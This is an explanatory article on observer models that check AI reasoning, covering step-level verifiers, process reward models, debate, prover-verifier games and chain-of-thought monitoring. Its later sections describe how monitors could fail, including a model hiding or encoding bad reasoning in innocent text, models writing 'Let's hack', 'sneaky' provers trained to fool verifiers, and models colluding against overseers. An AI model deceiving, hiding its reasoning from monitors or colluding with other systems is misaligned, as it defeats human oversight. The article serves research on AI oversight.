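# Automatic checking of AI systems' reasoning by observer models: feasibility and cost

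## What does it mean for an observer to check an AI system's reasoning?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. These models solve many-step problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Most of the chain of thought is in ordinary language, so a person or another program can read it.

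An observer is a model or program that reads the reasoning another AI system has written and judges whether each step follows from what came before. Many papers call this a "verifier", "critic" or "judge". An observer's approval means only that it judged the steps to follow. The answer may still be wrong, the facts behind it may be false, or the system may have reached its answer in a different way from the one it wrote down.

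### Traces and steps

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides step-by-step reasoning into the query (the question plus any documents supplied with it), the trace and the answer. A trace is one complete written chain of thought for one problem.

An observer needs the reasoning trace divided into steps. Usually a new step starts at each sentence or blank line, but models differ a good deal in how often they break lines, so the same argument can be divided into four steps or fifteen. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had this problem with *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the first error. They had a language model redo the breaks and discarded the few solutions whose final answer changed in the process. Any figure for "steps judged correctly" therefore depends partly on how large someone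 decided a step should be.

### The observer as a function

The cleanest definition comes from Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, who needed one for a theory of how observers learn from examples. Write x for the problem and τ₁, τ₂, …, τₗ for the steps so far. An observer is a function h with

h(x, τ₁, …, τₗ) = YES or NO.

If all the earlier steps are correct, the observer should output YES when the latest step τₗ is a valid inference from the problem and those steps, and NO when it is not. If any earlier step is faulty, any output is acceptable.

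To check a whole trace, one runs h on the first step, then on the first two, then on the first three, and so on to the end. If every output is YES, the observer accepts the trace. Otherwise, the first NO marks the first error.

Because of the assumption about earlier steps, the observer only has to decide whether a step follows from the ones before it, without solving the problem itself. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption about reasoning, and that they also assume an oracle, such as a human expert, whose verdicts determine which steps are valid. Real experts are less reliable than this oracle. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave each solution to three of them, and added up to two more until three agreed. They still had to discard about 30% of the solutions. Among the faulty solutions they kept from Omni-MATH,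 a set of olympiad-level problems, the first three experts had agreed only 47.8% of the time.

The definition also ignores progress. A trace that restates the problem ten times and stops would pass, since each line follows from the last.

Many observers return a number, although the definition calls for a yes or no. Process reward models, reviewed in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), typically give each step a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts a step as valid if it scores 0.5 or more. A decent argument for graded verdicts is that reasoning in ordinary language seldom gives strict proof. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Sarah, who puts on running shoes and stretches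 by the sidewalk as the sun sets. She is probably going for an evening run, and a model might put the probability at 0.85, but nothing guarantees it.

### An invoice for $450

Suppose a company tells an AI system that every invoice above $500 needs a signature, then asks whether a $450 invoice needs one. The system writes, "The invoice is below $500, so it needs no signature."

The step is invalid because the rule doesn't cover invoices of $500 or less. The company might also require a signature on every invoice from a new supplier. If this invoice comes from a new supplier, both given statements are true but the conclusion is false, so the conclusion does not follow from them. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". The step would be valid if the rule were that *only* invoices above $500 need a signature.

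Even if anybody in the office would understand the "only" anyway, it belongs in the problem, where the observer can use it. Whether the invoice step passes also depends on the definition of validity. Strictly, a valid step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, taking those as given. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some evaluation methods require just that a step not contradict what came before, and the invoice step meets that looser standard.

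**Correct answer.** Suppose the company has no other signature rule. Then "no signature" is correct, but the step that led there is still invalid. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and before, so the rates are dated, but the problem persists. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of correct answers with invalid reasoning. They took correct solutions and shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, dropped a premise from the problem, or had a model write a circular argument to the same answer. Nine models then graded these solutions. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the best grader, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4% of the solutions as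 flawed, and GPT-5 recognised 51.6%.

Part of that shortfall may come from disagreement about definitions. The models did worst on solutions with a deleted step, and human graders were close to chance on those too. Lee and Hockenmaier would call the step after such a gap incoherent but still valid, because a reader could eventually derive it from what is written. How much one step may skip is a convention, and an observer can apply it only if someone has specified it.

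**True premise.** Suppose the trace reads, "This invoice is for $540, so it needs a signature." The inference is valid, but the amount was miscopied from the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier call this a failure of groundedness, and an observer can catch it by comparing the step with the problem. The observer cannot catch the error if a clerk typed $450 into the problem when the paper invoice was for $4,500. You and colleagues assume the given statements are true and leave verifying them to some outside check. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), which presents a labelled dataset of reasoning chains, also distinguishes between steps within the trace that contain knowledge to verify against an external source and logical steps, which are correct if they can be inferred from the previous steps. An observer therefore cannot check the factual steps by reading the trace alone.

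Stated reasoning is **faithful** when it reflects the process that produced the answer. If the system had learned from past approvals that this supplier's invoices always go through unsigned, answered on that basis, and added the sentence about $500 afterwards, the trace would be unfaithful even if its logic were valid. A trace can also be faithful and contain an invalid step, as it would if the system really did reason "below $500, so no signature". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple test, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. Here one would change $450 to $650 in the trace and let the system finish. If it still concludes that no signature is necessary, the written steps probably had little to do with the answer.

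An observer that sees only the text of one trace cannot run this test, and measuring how often stated reasoning differs from actual reasoning requires separate experiments. The term "faithfulness" can be misleading here. Lee and Hockenmaier report that its most common use in the literature is consistency with the query and the previous steps, which is closer to groundedness and validity than to a match between stated and actual reasoning.

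### Three tasks for an observer

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions that frontier models had written to recent olympiad-level problems, had mathematicians label all 1,860 steps, and set observers three tasks on the same material:

- *Judge every step.* The observer returns a yes or no for each one.
- *Judge the whole trace.* There is one verdict, and a single faulty step makes the trace faulty.
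- *Find the first error.* The observer returns the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if there is none.

In principle, a full set of step verdicts is enough to answer the other two questions. But the tasks differ in difficulty. An observer that wrongly objects to step 2 and misses the real mistake in step 5 has still rejected a faulty trace, so it succeeds at the whole-trace task but fails the other two.

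The prompt also determines how strict a verdict on a whole trace is. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes one prompt under which the model reads the steps in order and stops at the first that is false or critically unjustified, ignoring minor notational issues. Another prompt lets a proof pass if a reasonable mathematician would accept it, even if it has small gaps, so the same proof could fail under the first prompt and pass under the second.

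### Steps that build on an error

ProcessBench uses only the first-error task, as does the formal treatment in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). Zheng and colleagues' reason is that once a trace contains an error, it is debatable what "correct" means for the steps after it. For example, if a solution gets x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may contain no new mistakes but still produce a wrong answer.

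*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes native errors, which are mistakes in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are logically valid steps that rest on a wrong premise from earlier. Benchmarks differ on whether accumulation errors count as incorrect. Pandit and colleagues mark them all as incorrect, following competition practice. Their example for annotators is a trace that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, where the second step is marked incorrect even though the addition is right. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step counts as incorrect if it uses the error to advance the argument, but a step that only restates the argument so far can still be correct.

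Suppose the trace has three steps and the invoice problem includes one more rule that invoices needing no signature go out for payment the same day.

| Step in the trace | Valid given the earlier steps? | Label under the rule of *AudioProcessBench* | Label under the rule of Pandit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The invoice is below $500, so it needs no signature. | No | Incorrect | Incorrect |
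| 2. So far, then: no signature needed. | Yes | Correct | Incorrect |
| 3. Invoices that need no signature go out the same day, so this one goes out today. | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The same three sentences contain one, two or three faulty steps, depending on the rule used. The first-error task is useful because its answer is step 1 under every rule, but it tests nothing after the first mistake.

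To apply the strict rule, an observer must keep track of which earlier steps have failed. The method of You et al. does this by checking each step only against claims that have already passed. Step 1 is therefore excluded from the premises, which leaves step 3 without support, and the observer flags it.

### Missed errors, false alarms and Balanced F1

An observer can miss an error by accepting a faulty step or trace, or raise a false alarm by flagging a correct one. Balcan and colleagues call these soundness mistakes and completeness mistakes, respectively. On the first-error task, they count naming a location too late as a soundness mistake and naming one too early as a completeness mistake. They argue that missed errors usually do more harm, because the system then builds on the mistake, whereas it can try again after a false alarm.

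Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be higher for an observer that catches no faulty steps than for one that catches most of them. If 90 of 100 steps are correct and 10 are faulty, an observer that accepts every step has an accuracy of 90%. An observer that accepts 81 of the correct steps and flags 8 of the faulty ones has an accuracy of 89%.

Balanced F1 repairs this. Let a be the share of correct steps that the observer accepts and b the share of faulty steps that it flags. Then

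Balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

the harmonic mean of the two, which sits close to the lower one. The observer that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, and scores 0. The second has a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, and scores about 0.85. An observer that flips a coin gets 0.5. ProcessBench and many papers after it call this number simply "F1", which invites confusion with the standard F1 score, a different quantity built from precision and recall.

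Some observers accept nearly every step they check. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 98.4% of the correct steps and flagged 10.1% of the faulty ones. That works out to about 61% accuracy, barely above the 58% that accepting every step would score. Its Balanced F1 was 18 out of 100.

Scores are comparable only within a task. In the same study, GPT-5 scored 90 on whole traces, 86 on single steps and 70 on finding the first error. Scores also depend on how the model is asked. When the researchers took the first error from a model's step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52 to 63 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45 to 34.

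Balanced F1 also doesn't account for how rare errors are. If the second observer from the example above checks 1,000 steps of which only 10 are faulty, it flags 8 of those and 99 correct steps. Its Balanced F1 is still 0.85, but only about one flag in thirteen points to a real error, and somebody has to look at all 107 flagged steps.

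## Who proposed such observers, and what for?

Some researchers have proposed observers to catch bad reasoning, so that a person who cannot solve a problem can tell whether the system's argument is sound. Others have proposed them to catch bad intent, so that a developer can learn, before the system acts, whether it is planning something forbidden, such as deceiving its users.

An observer can succeed at checking reasoning and fail at checking intent, or the reverse. Suppose the company in the invoice example requires a signature only for invoices above $500. A system with a $4,500 bill to pay writes, "If the supplier splits this into ten invoices of $450, none of them needs a signature, and nobody will look." The inference about signatures is valid, but acting on it would do more harm than the invalid step in the original example. An observer of reasoning should accept the inference, but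 an observer of intent should raise an alarm.

### Debate before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that a second AI system point out flaws in the first system's answers, and that the first be able to reply. People can train a system by demonstration if they can do the task themselves, or by rating its work if they can recognise a good result. The second system is meant to help when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice.

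Two agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. The verdict is used to train the agents, and after training people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two opponents thought decisive, not a full list of considerations about both places. The scheme depends on the paper's stated central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

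They also give a theoretical reason for hope. Replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent supplies a solution x and H checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form ∃x. H(q, x), the class NP. If two agents alternate, the form becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

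so Alice wins if she has a move that works against every reply. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob identifies a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until one number remains, which the judge tests for primality. The judge can therefore catch any false total with some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

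Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The theorem assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper does not formally analyse the game. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) partly addresses these problems with a formal protocol in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its computing time is bounded.

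Debate about a long written proof amounts to the first-error task with two assistants. Alice claims that a certain lemma on page 1729 is the first mistake, Bob says it follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can check. Alice can't switch to another line, because she claimed to have found the *first* flaw. According to the paper, this may still leave readers uneasy, because a judge may fail to check inferences full of unfamiliar words or lose track of a debate 100 statements long. People also show belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits what they already believed. The suggested remedies include majority votes, giving better judges more weight, and practice.

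Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human judges' verdicts and letting it judge most debates. This model could be weaker than the debaters if judging is easier than debating.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The result supports the idea that opponents select useful evidence, but it's weak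 evidence about reasoning, because a debater could not lie about a pixel and the judge had no argument to follow.

### Argument networks

In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Tor Økland Barstad proposes that an AI system write out the whole argument as a network, whereas debate follows one path through an argument. Each node holds either an assumption or a single step from assumptions to a conclusion. A reviewer judges one node at a time, preferably without knowing what the full argument is about.

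In practice, people would review few or none of the nodes. Barstad relies on models that predict how human reviewers would judge each node, including how confident they would be and whether they would find its terms clear. A score function combines these predictions into a score for the network, and a high score is supposed to mean that the network's conclusion is reliable, for instance that a piece of code works as described.

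Barstad proposes checking the score function by measuring its "wiggle room". The designers ask AI systems for the best possible networks arguing for and against a claim. If both score highly, the score doesn't track the truth, and the designers have to tighten the rules, perhaps by allowing fewer forms of argument or giving more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool.

Barstad acknowledges that low wiggle room is necessary but not sufficient. A score function that rewarded one favoured conclusion would have low wiggle room, because it would never give high scores to both sides. Barstad would therefore let AI systems propose score functions only in a restricted format that makes it difficult to reward a chosen conclusion in this way.

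In an unfinished draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad lists demanding prerequisites for the proposal: AI of roughly human level, successful containment of that AI, reliable predictors of human judgement, and systems that try to maximise their score on every request. Barstad did not expect the technique to work well with the systems of the time, and offers no experiment to support it.

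### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did run experiments, on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A smaller model, the verifier, reads each one and scores how likely its answer is to be correct. Ideally the pair would satisfy two conditions:

- *Completeness.* The prover's solution to every problem is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
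- *Soundness.* The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Soundness is more demanding here than on an ordinary test set, because it covers solutions written to fool the verifier.

Training runs in rounds. In each round the researchers first train a new verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture that includes solutions from earlier rounds. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning, which gives a model a reward for each output and makes highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. The prompt assigns the prover a role at random. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. In the most effective version, the reward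 was

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution's correctness fits the role,
- −V′ if V′ is positive and its correctness does not fit,
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

Each round's sneaky solutions then help train the next verifier. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if a prover could be any function from problems to solutions, the ideal prover-verifier pairs would be exactly the equilibria of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as it can. Real language models don't meet that assumption, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

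For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to give correct answers. It became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

The helpful prover also became more accurate than the model it started from, and at the end of training the contractors could judge its solutions about as well as they could judge that model's. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of loss a "legibility tax".

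Training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing budget. At 1/10,000, training was unstable, and the resulting provers were weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover was strong, but people had trouble checking its solutions and the verifier stopped becoming more robust. Poor training settings may explain some of this.

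The verifier's approval does not guarantee that the reasoning is valid. It was trained only on whether final answers were correct, so a solution that reached the right answer through an invalid step counted as correct. Training also requires problems with known answers, and the researchers did not test whether the verifier's skill carries over from these to harder questions that nobody can answer.

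### Supervising the process

Ought, a research organisation, argued in 2022 for process supervision, which judges the steps a system takes to reach its answer instead of the outcome. Training on outcomes rewards a correct answer however the system arrived at it.

Ought built on its earlier idea of factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to a debate narrowing down to a claim that is easy to check. In Ought's version, a model handles each step without seeing the larger context. Each step can use only what earlier steps passed to it in writing, so the written record is more likely to be complete and to have caused the conclusion. The model's reasoning within each step remains hidden, but the steps are small.

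In one of Ought's examples, the question was whether a scientific paper used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Software recorded the input and output of each sub-question, so a person could open any step and find where the reasoning went wrong. This finding helps the developer repair the procedure. Ought avoided training the whole chain on its final results because that would have rewarded any step that helped, even one a person couldn't follow. Other researchers use process reward models to turn judgements of steps into a training signal.

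### Externalized reasoning oversight

Also in 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight" to detect bad intent. Language models had recently improved at logical problems by writing out their steps, and Lanham suggested checking those steps for deception, power-seeking and other reasoning that developers would not approve of.

The proposal has three parts. First, researchers need tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, so that unacceptable reasoning could not happen unseen. Second, they need models that pass those tests. Lanham suggested, for example, using models with fewer layers, which can do less reasoning internally and so depend more on what they write. Third, automated observers read the reasoning as it appears, before the system acts on it. If an observer finds something unacceptable, the developer blocks the action and raises an alarm.

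Lanham also considered training the model on people's approval of its reasoning, but warned that this could teach it to hide the bad parts, even by encoding them in innocent-looking text.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) took up the same idea in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, when companies were already selling models trained to reason at length. The group of about 40 included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the debate paper. Their observer, which they call a monitor, reads the chain of thought and other relevant information and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. Developers can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it further. An observer that raises many false alarms can still be useful if having the model try again takes little compute.

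Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal its intent. The first is that models often tend to write down what they are doing. In several studies, misbehaving models wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". The second reason is more important, because a model could lose that tendency. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through a fixed number of layers, and only the written text brings it back to the bottom. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. People may still be unable to read that text, and it may not contain the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

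Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well observers can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model. They want such monitoring to supplement other safety work, because changes in training could easily destroy its usefulness. One such change is process supervision, in which developers reward a model for writing steps that look valid. The steps may then become a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Using an observer of reasoning to supply a training reward could therefore make an observer of intent that reads the same text less reliable. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out process supervision, and say a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability.

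### Which proposals need faithful reasoning?

Debate, argument networks and prover-verifier games don't need a faithful trace. A valid proof is still valid if the system found the theorem by some other route and wrote the proof afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility lets a reader check a solution while ignoring how the prover reasoned.

Lanham's proposal and chain-of-thought monitoring depend on faithfulness, at least for the reasoning that would reveal a harmful plan, but don't need an observer that can judge validity. A plan to steal data is alarming even if it contains a logical mistake. Ought's approach needs steps that are sound and that actually produced the answer.

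### Does written justification cost performance?

An early critic of Lanham's proposal objected that many decisions are easier to make than to justify. The critic argued that a system that must explain each step in words will lose to one that doesn't, and that developers will choose the stronger system. The critic exempted mathematical proofs and programming, where the result can be trusted regardless of how someone found it.

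Irving and colleagues had anticipated a version of this, in which a model might need extra capacity to argue for an answer that it could otherwise just give. They replied that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think anyway, and that answers nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use. A defender of Ought's approach conceded more, expecting that large systems trained end to end would eventually beat those with human-readable parts, and that a fusion reactor controller would be at a heavy disadvantage if it had to explain itself in English. The defender hoped that readable systems would still be useful enough, because so much of the economy already runs on writing and code.

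Writing out reasoning now seems less of a burden than the objection supposed, since models solve hard problems better with a chain of thought than without one. The burden comes from making the text easy to check. The same critic predicted that training for correct answers would make the written reasoning less like ordinary language, and the unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' comparison fit that prediction.

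Their legibility tax is direct evidence that making reasoning easier to check can reduce accuracy, though the reduction may be smaller than they measured. They trained the prover to find the answer and explain it in the same text, and they suggest that one model could instead reason freely while another rewrites the result for the reader. That would suit an observer that checks reasoning, but not one that checks intent, which needs the original text.

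### Must the observer know what to ask?

Another critic of Lanham's proposal guessed that humans almost always drive species to extinction as a side effect of something else, such as clearing forests or spraying pesticides. A powerful AI system might likewise cause a disaster as a side effect of a large project, and its reasoning would contain no hostile thought for an observer to find. The observer would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan on its own. Developers could require the system to consider whether its plan kills people, but they would not think of every other harm to ask about. Asking the system which questions matter would help only if they could already trust its answer.

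Lanham replied that the proposal was meant to address one especially dangerous failure, in which a system reasons in ways people would disapprove of, and that other failures would remain. Several models with different training and prompts might also notice side effects that the acting system had ignored. The reply narrows the proposal's claim but does not answer the objection.

The objection has less force against observers of reasoning, which always check whether a step follows. But a valid plan can still have terrible effects that it never mentions. Debate partly addresses this, because the opponent has a reason to raise the missing question, as Alice did with the passport. That helps only if the opponent sees the problem and the judge can recognise it.

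### Can several observers fail together?

Korbak and colleagues recommend several layers of monitoring and hope that the layers' failures will be uncorrelated. If two observers each accept 10% of faulty traces and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faulty traces will get past both. But if they make the same mistakes, 10% will still get through, and the second observer will add cost without catching any more faults.

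Models might also cooperate against their overseers. Lanham thought this would be much harder for a varied group of models that could communicate only in readable text. Irving and colleagues instead rely on debaters with opposed interests. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected this because the debaters could then agree on a consistent lie.

Debaters with opposed interests can still share blind spots. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters so that neither is much stronger than the other, but Bob may then overlook the same flaws as Alice. A model may also find it easier to predict the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why their verifier failed to become more robust when it was the same size as the prover.

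## How does a language model check reasoning step by step?

Language models check reasoning in two main ways. A process reward model scores each step without writing any text. A generative verifier writes out its check and then gives a verdict. Developers usually build both from ordinary language models, so the differences are in the training and the output used.

### How a process reward model produces a score

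A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that depends on that token and the text before it. Normally a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. In a process reward model, the final layer produces a score instead.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a typical design. They insert a marker after every step and take the hidden state at each marker. A small network turns the state after step t into two numbers, aₜ for "correct" and bₜ for "incorrect", and the score is

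rₜ = exp(aₜ) / (exp(aₜ) + exp(bₜ)).

With aₜ = 2 and bₜ = 0, the score is about 0.88. The score for step 3 can't depend on step 4, because the hidden state reflects only earlier text. The model can therefore score every step of a trace in one pass, which is fast, but it can't redo a long calculation before giving a score.

During training, each step has a label yₜ, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, and the model adjusts to reduce the penalty

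−[yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)].

A score of 0.9 on a faulty step gives a loss of 2.3, while a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9, so training penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The model learns to predict the labels, so its score measures validity only if the labels do.

### Labels from people

The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The labelers knew each problem's final answer but had no reference solution. They marked a step as neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. They marked all remaining steps as negative, including valid ones that skipped over a page of algebra.

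Labelers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The model must have scored at least one step in each solution incorrectly, so the labels were especially informative. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

Lightman and colleagues tested their step-scoring model by having it choose one solution from many for each of 500 problems. Its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, which beat both a majority vote and a model trained only on final answers. The models are old now, but most later work uses the same kind of test. It measures whether the scores help find right answers, but gives little evidence about whether the low-scoring steps were invalid.

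As with benchmarks, training labels follow different rules for steps after the first error. In most of PRM800K, the labelers stopped at the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every later step as incorrect, which teaches a model to report whether an error has occurred so far. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, marks only the steps where a violation occurs. Two models trained under these last two rules could give opposite scores to the same step, and both could be correct under their own rules.

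### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure. It needs only problems with known answers:

1. Cut a trace off after step t.
2. Have a solver model finish the solution K times from that point.
3. Count how many of the K continuations reach the known answer.

If c of them do, the soft label for the step is c/K. The hard label is 1 if c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

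Suppose a shop has six boxes of 17 pens and 12 loose pens, so it has 114 pens in total. A trace that tries to work out the total begins, "Six boxes of 17 pens hold 112 pens." The correct product is 102. With K = 8, six continuations might correct the product and reach 114, while the other two add 12 to 112 and get 124. The faulty step then has a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

The table compares this step with three others. The counts are invented, and the invoice example assumes the company has no other signature rule.

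| Step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six boxes of 17 pens hold 102 pens. | Yes | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Six boxes of 17 pens hold 112 pens. | No | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The invoice is below $500, so it needs no signature. | No | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A sound first step on a problem too hard for the solver | Yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The soft label estimates the chance that this solver will succeed from this point, which depends on the solver's skill and the problem's difficulty as well as on the step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes labels of "value" (the chance of success) from labels of "correctness". A process reward model can use either kind, and its scores look the same in both cases.

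Sampling more continuations makes the soft label a more precise estimate of the chance of success, but it can make the hard label worse. The hard label marks a step as good if at least one of K continuations succeeds. If the solver recovers from an invalid step 30% of the time, the probability that the step is labelled good is 1 − 0.7ᴷ, which is 76% for K = 4 and 94% for K = 8. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand and found that the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at K = 4, and less often as K grew.

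The resulting observer was still good at choosing answers. Given 256 solutions per problem from the model DeepSeek-67B, it chose a right answer for 93.3% of grade-school problems, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote. On harder problems, it chose a right answer for 47.0%, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote. This makes sense because a solution's chance of success is close to what one wants to know when choosing among answers.

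One of the paper's own examples shows why the method is less suitable for checking validity. A solution to a Hungarian exam question added six terms that each contain 18 and got 90 instead of 108. The observer gave this step 0.53, which would pass a threshold of 0.5, and gave two later steps 0.38. A model trained only on final answers gave the whole faulty solution 0.84, so the step scores were more informative, but they didn't clearly flag the step with the error.

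### Labels from programs and other models

A solver can label reasoning steps as valid or invalid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes how to turn each step of a logic problem into a separate inference and check it with the solver Z3. The method requires the steps to be written in formal logic.

For reasoning in ordinary language, developers often ask a strong language model to label the steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) does this outside mathematics, using a rubric that rates each step good, OK or bad. A step can be rated good even if it heads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach is logical, but a correct step is rated bad if it takes extensive effort to verify. As with PRM800K, the label reflects both whether the step is valid and how easy it is to follow.

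These labels can be least reliable for the reasoning itself. *PRO-Step* (2026) examines labels for a system that searches for documents, reasons about them and answers. People agreed with the labelling model on 84% of steps in 50 traces. The paper also compares the labelling model with a frontier model using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. However, only 10% of the audited steps were reasoning steps, and the question was whether each gave "new useful information", which is vaguer than whether it follows from earlier steps.

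### Training without labels or answers

Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model with no step labels and no known answers. They start from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Let pₜ be its probability that step t is correct. The score for the claim that the first error is at step j is

S(j) = log(1 − pⱼ) + log p₁ + … + log pⱼ₋₁.

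Suppose a trace has three steps whose probabilities of being correct are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The probability that step 2 is the first error is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error. Step 2 is therefore the most likely location of the first error.

The new part of the method is scoring many traces together. The researchers put several traces into one input, each with a proposed error location, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They train the process reward model by reinforcement learning to propose locations that make the joint score high. The joint score can also become very high when every trace has the same proposed location, right or wrong, so the researchers had to correct for that.

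On ProcessBench, the trained model found first errors more often than the original model's probabilities did, with a Balanced F1 of 40 against 27 on the hardest problems. When it chose among eight solutions, it was right 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical model trained on the PRM800K labels. This near tie is weak evidence for dropping the labels, because the test hardly separates good observers from mediocre ones. Eight other supervised models also scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%.

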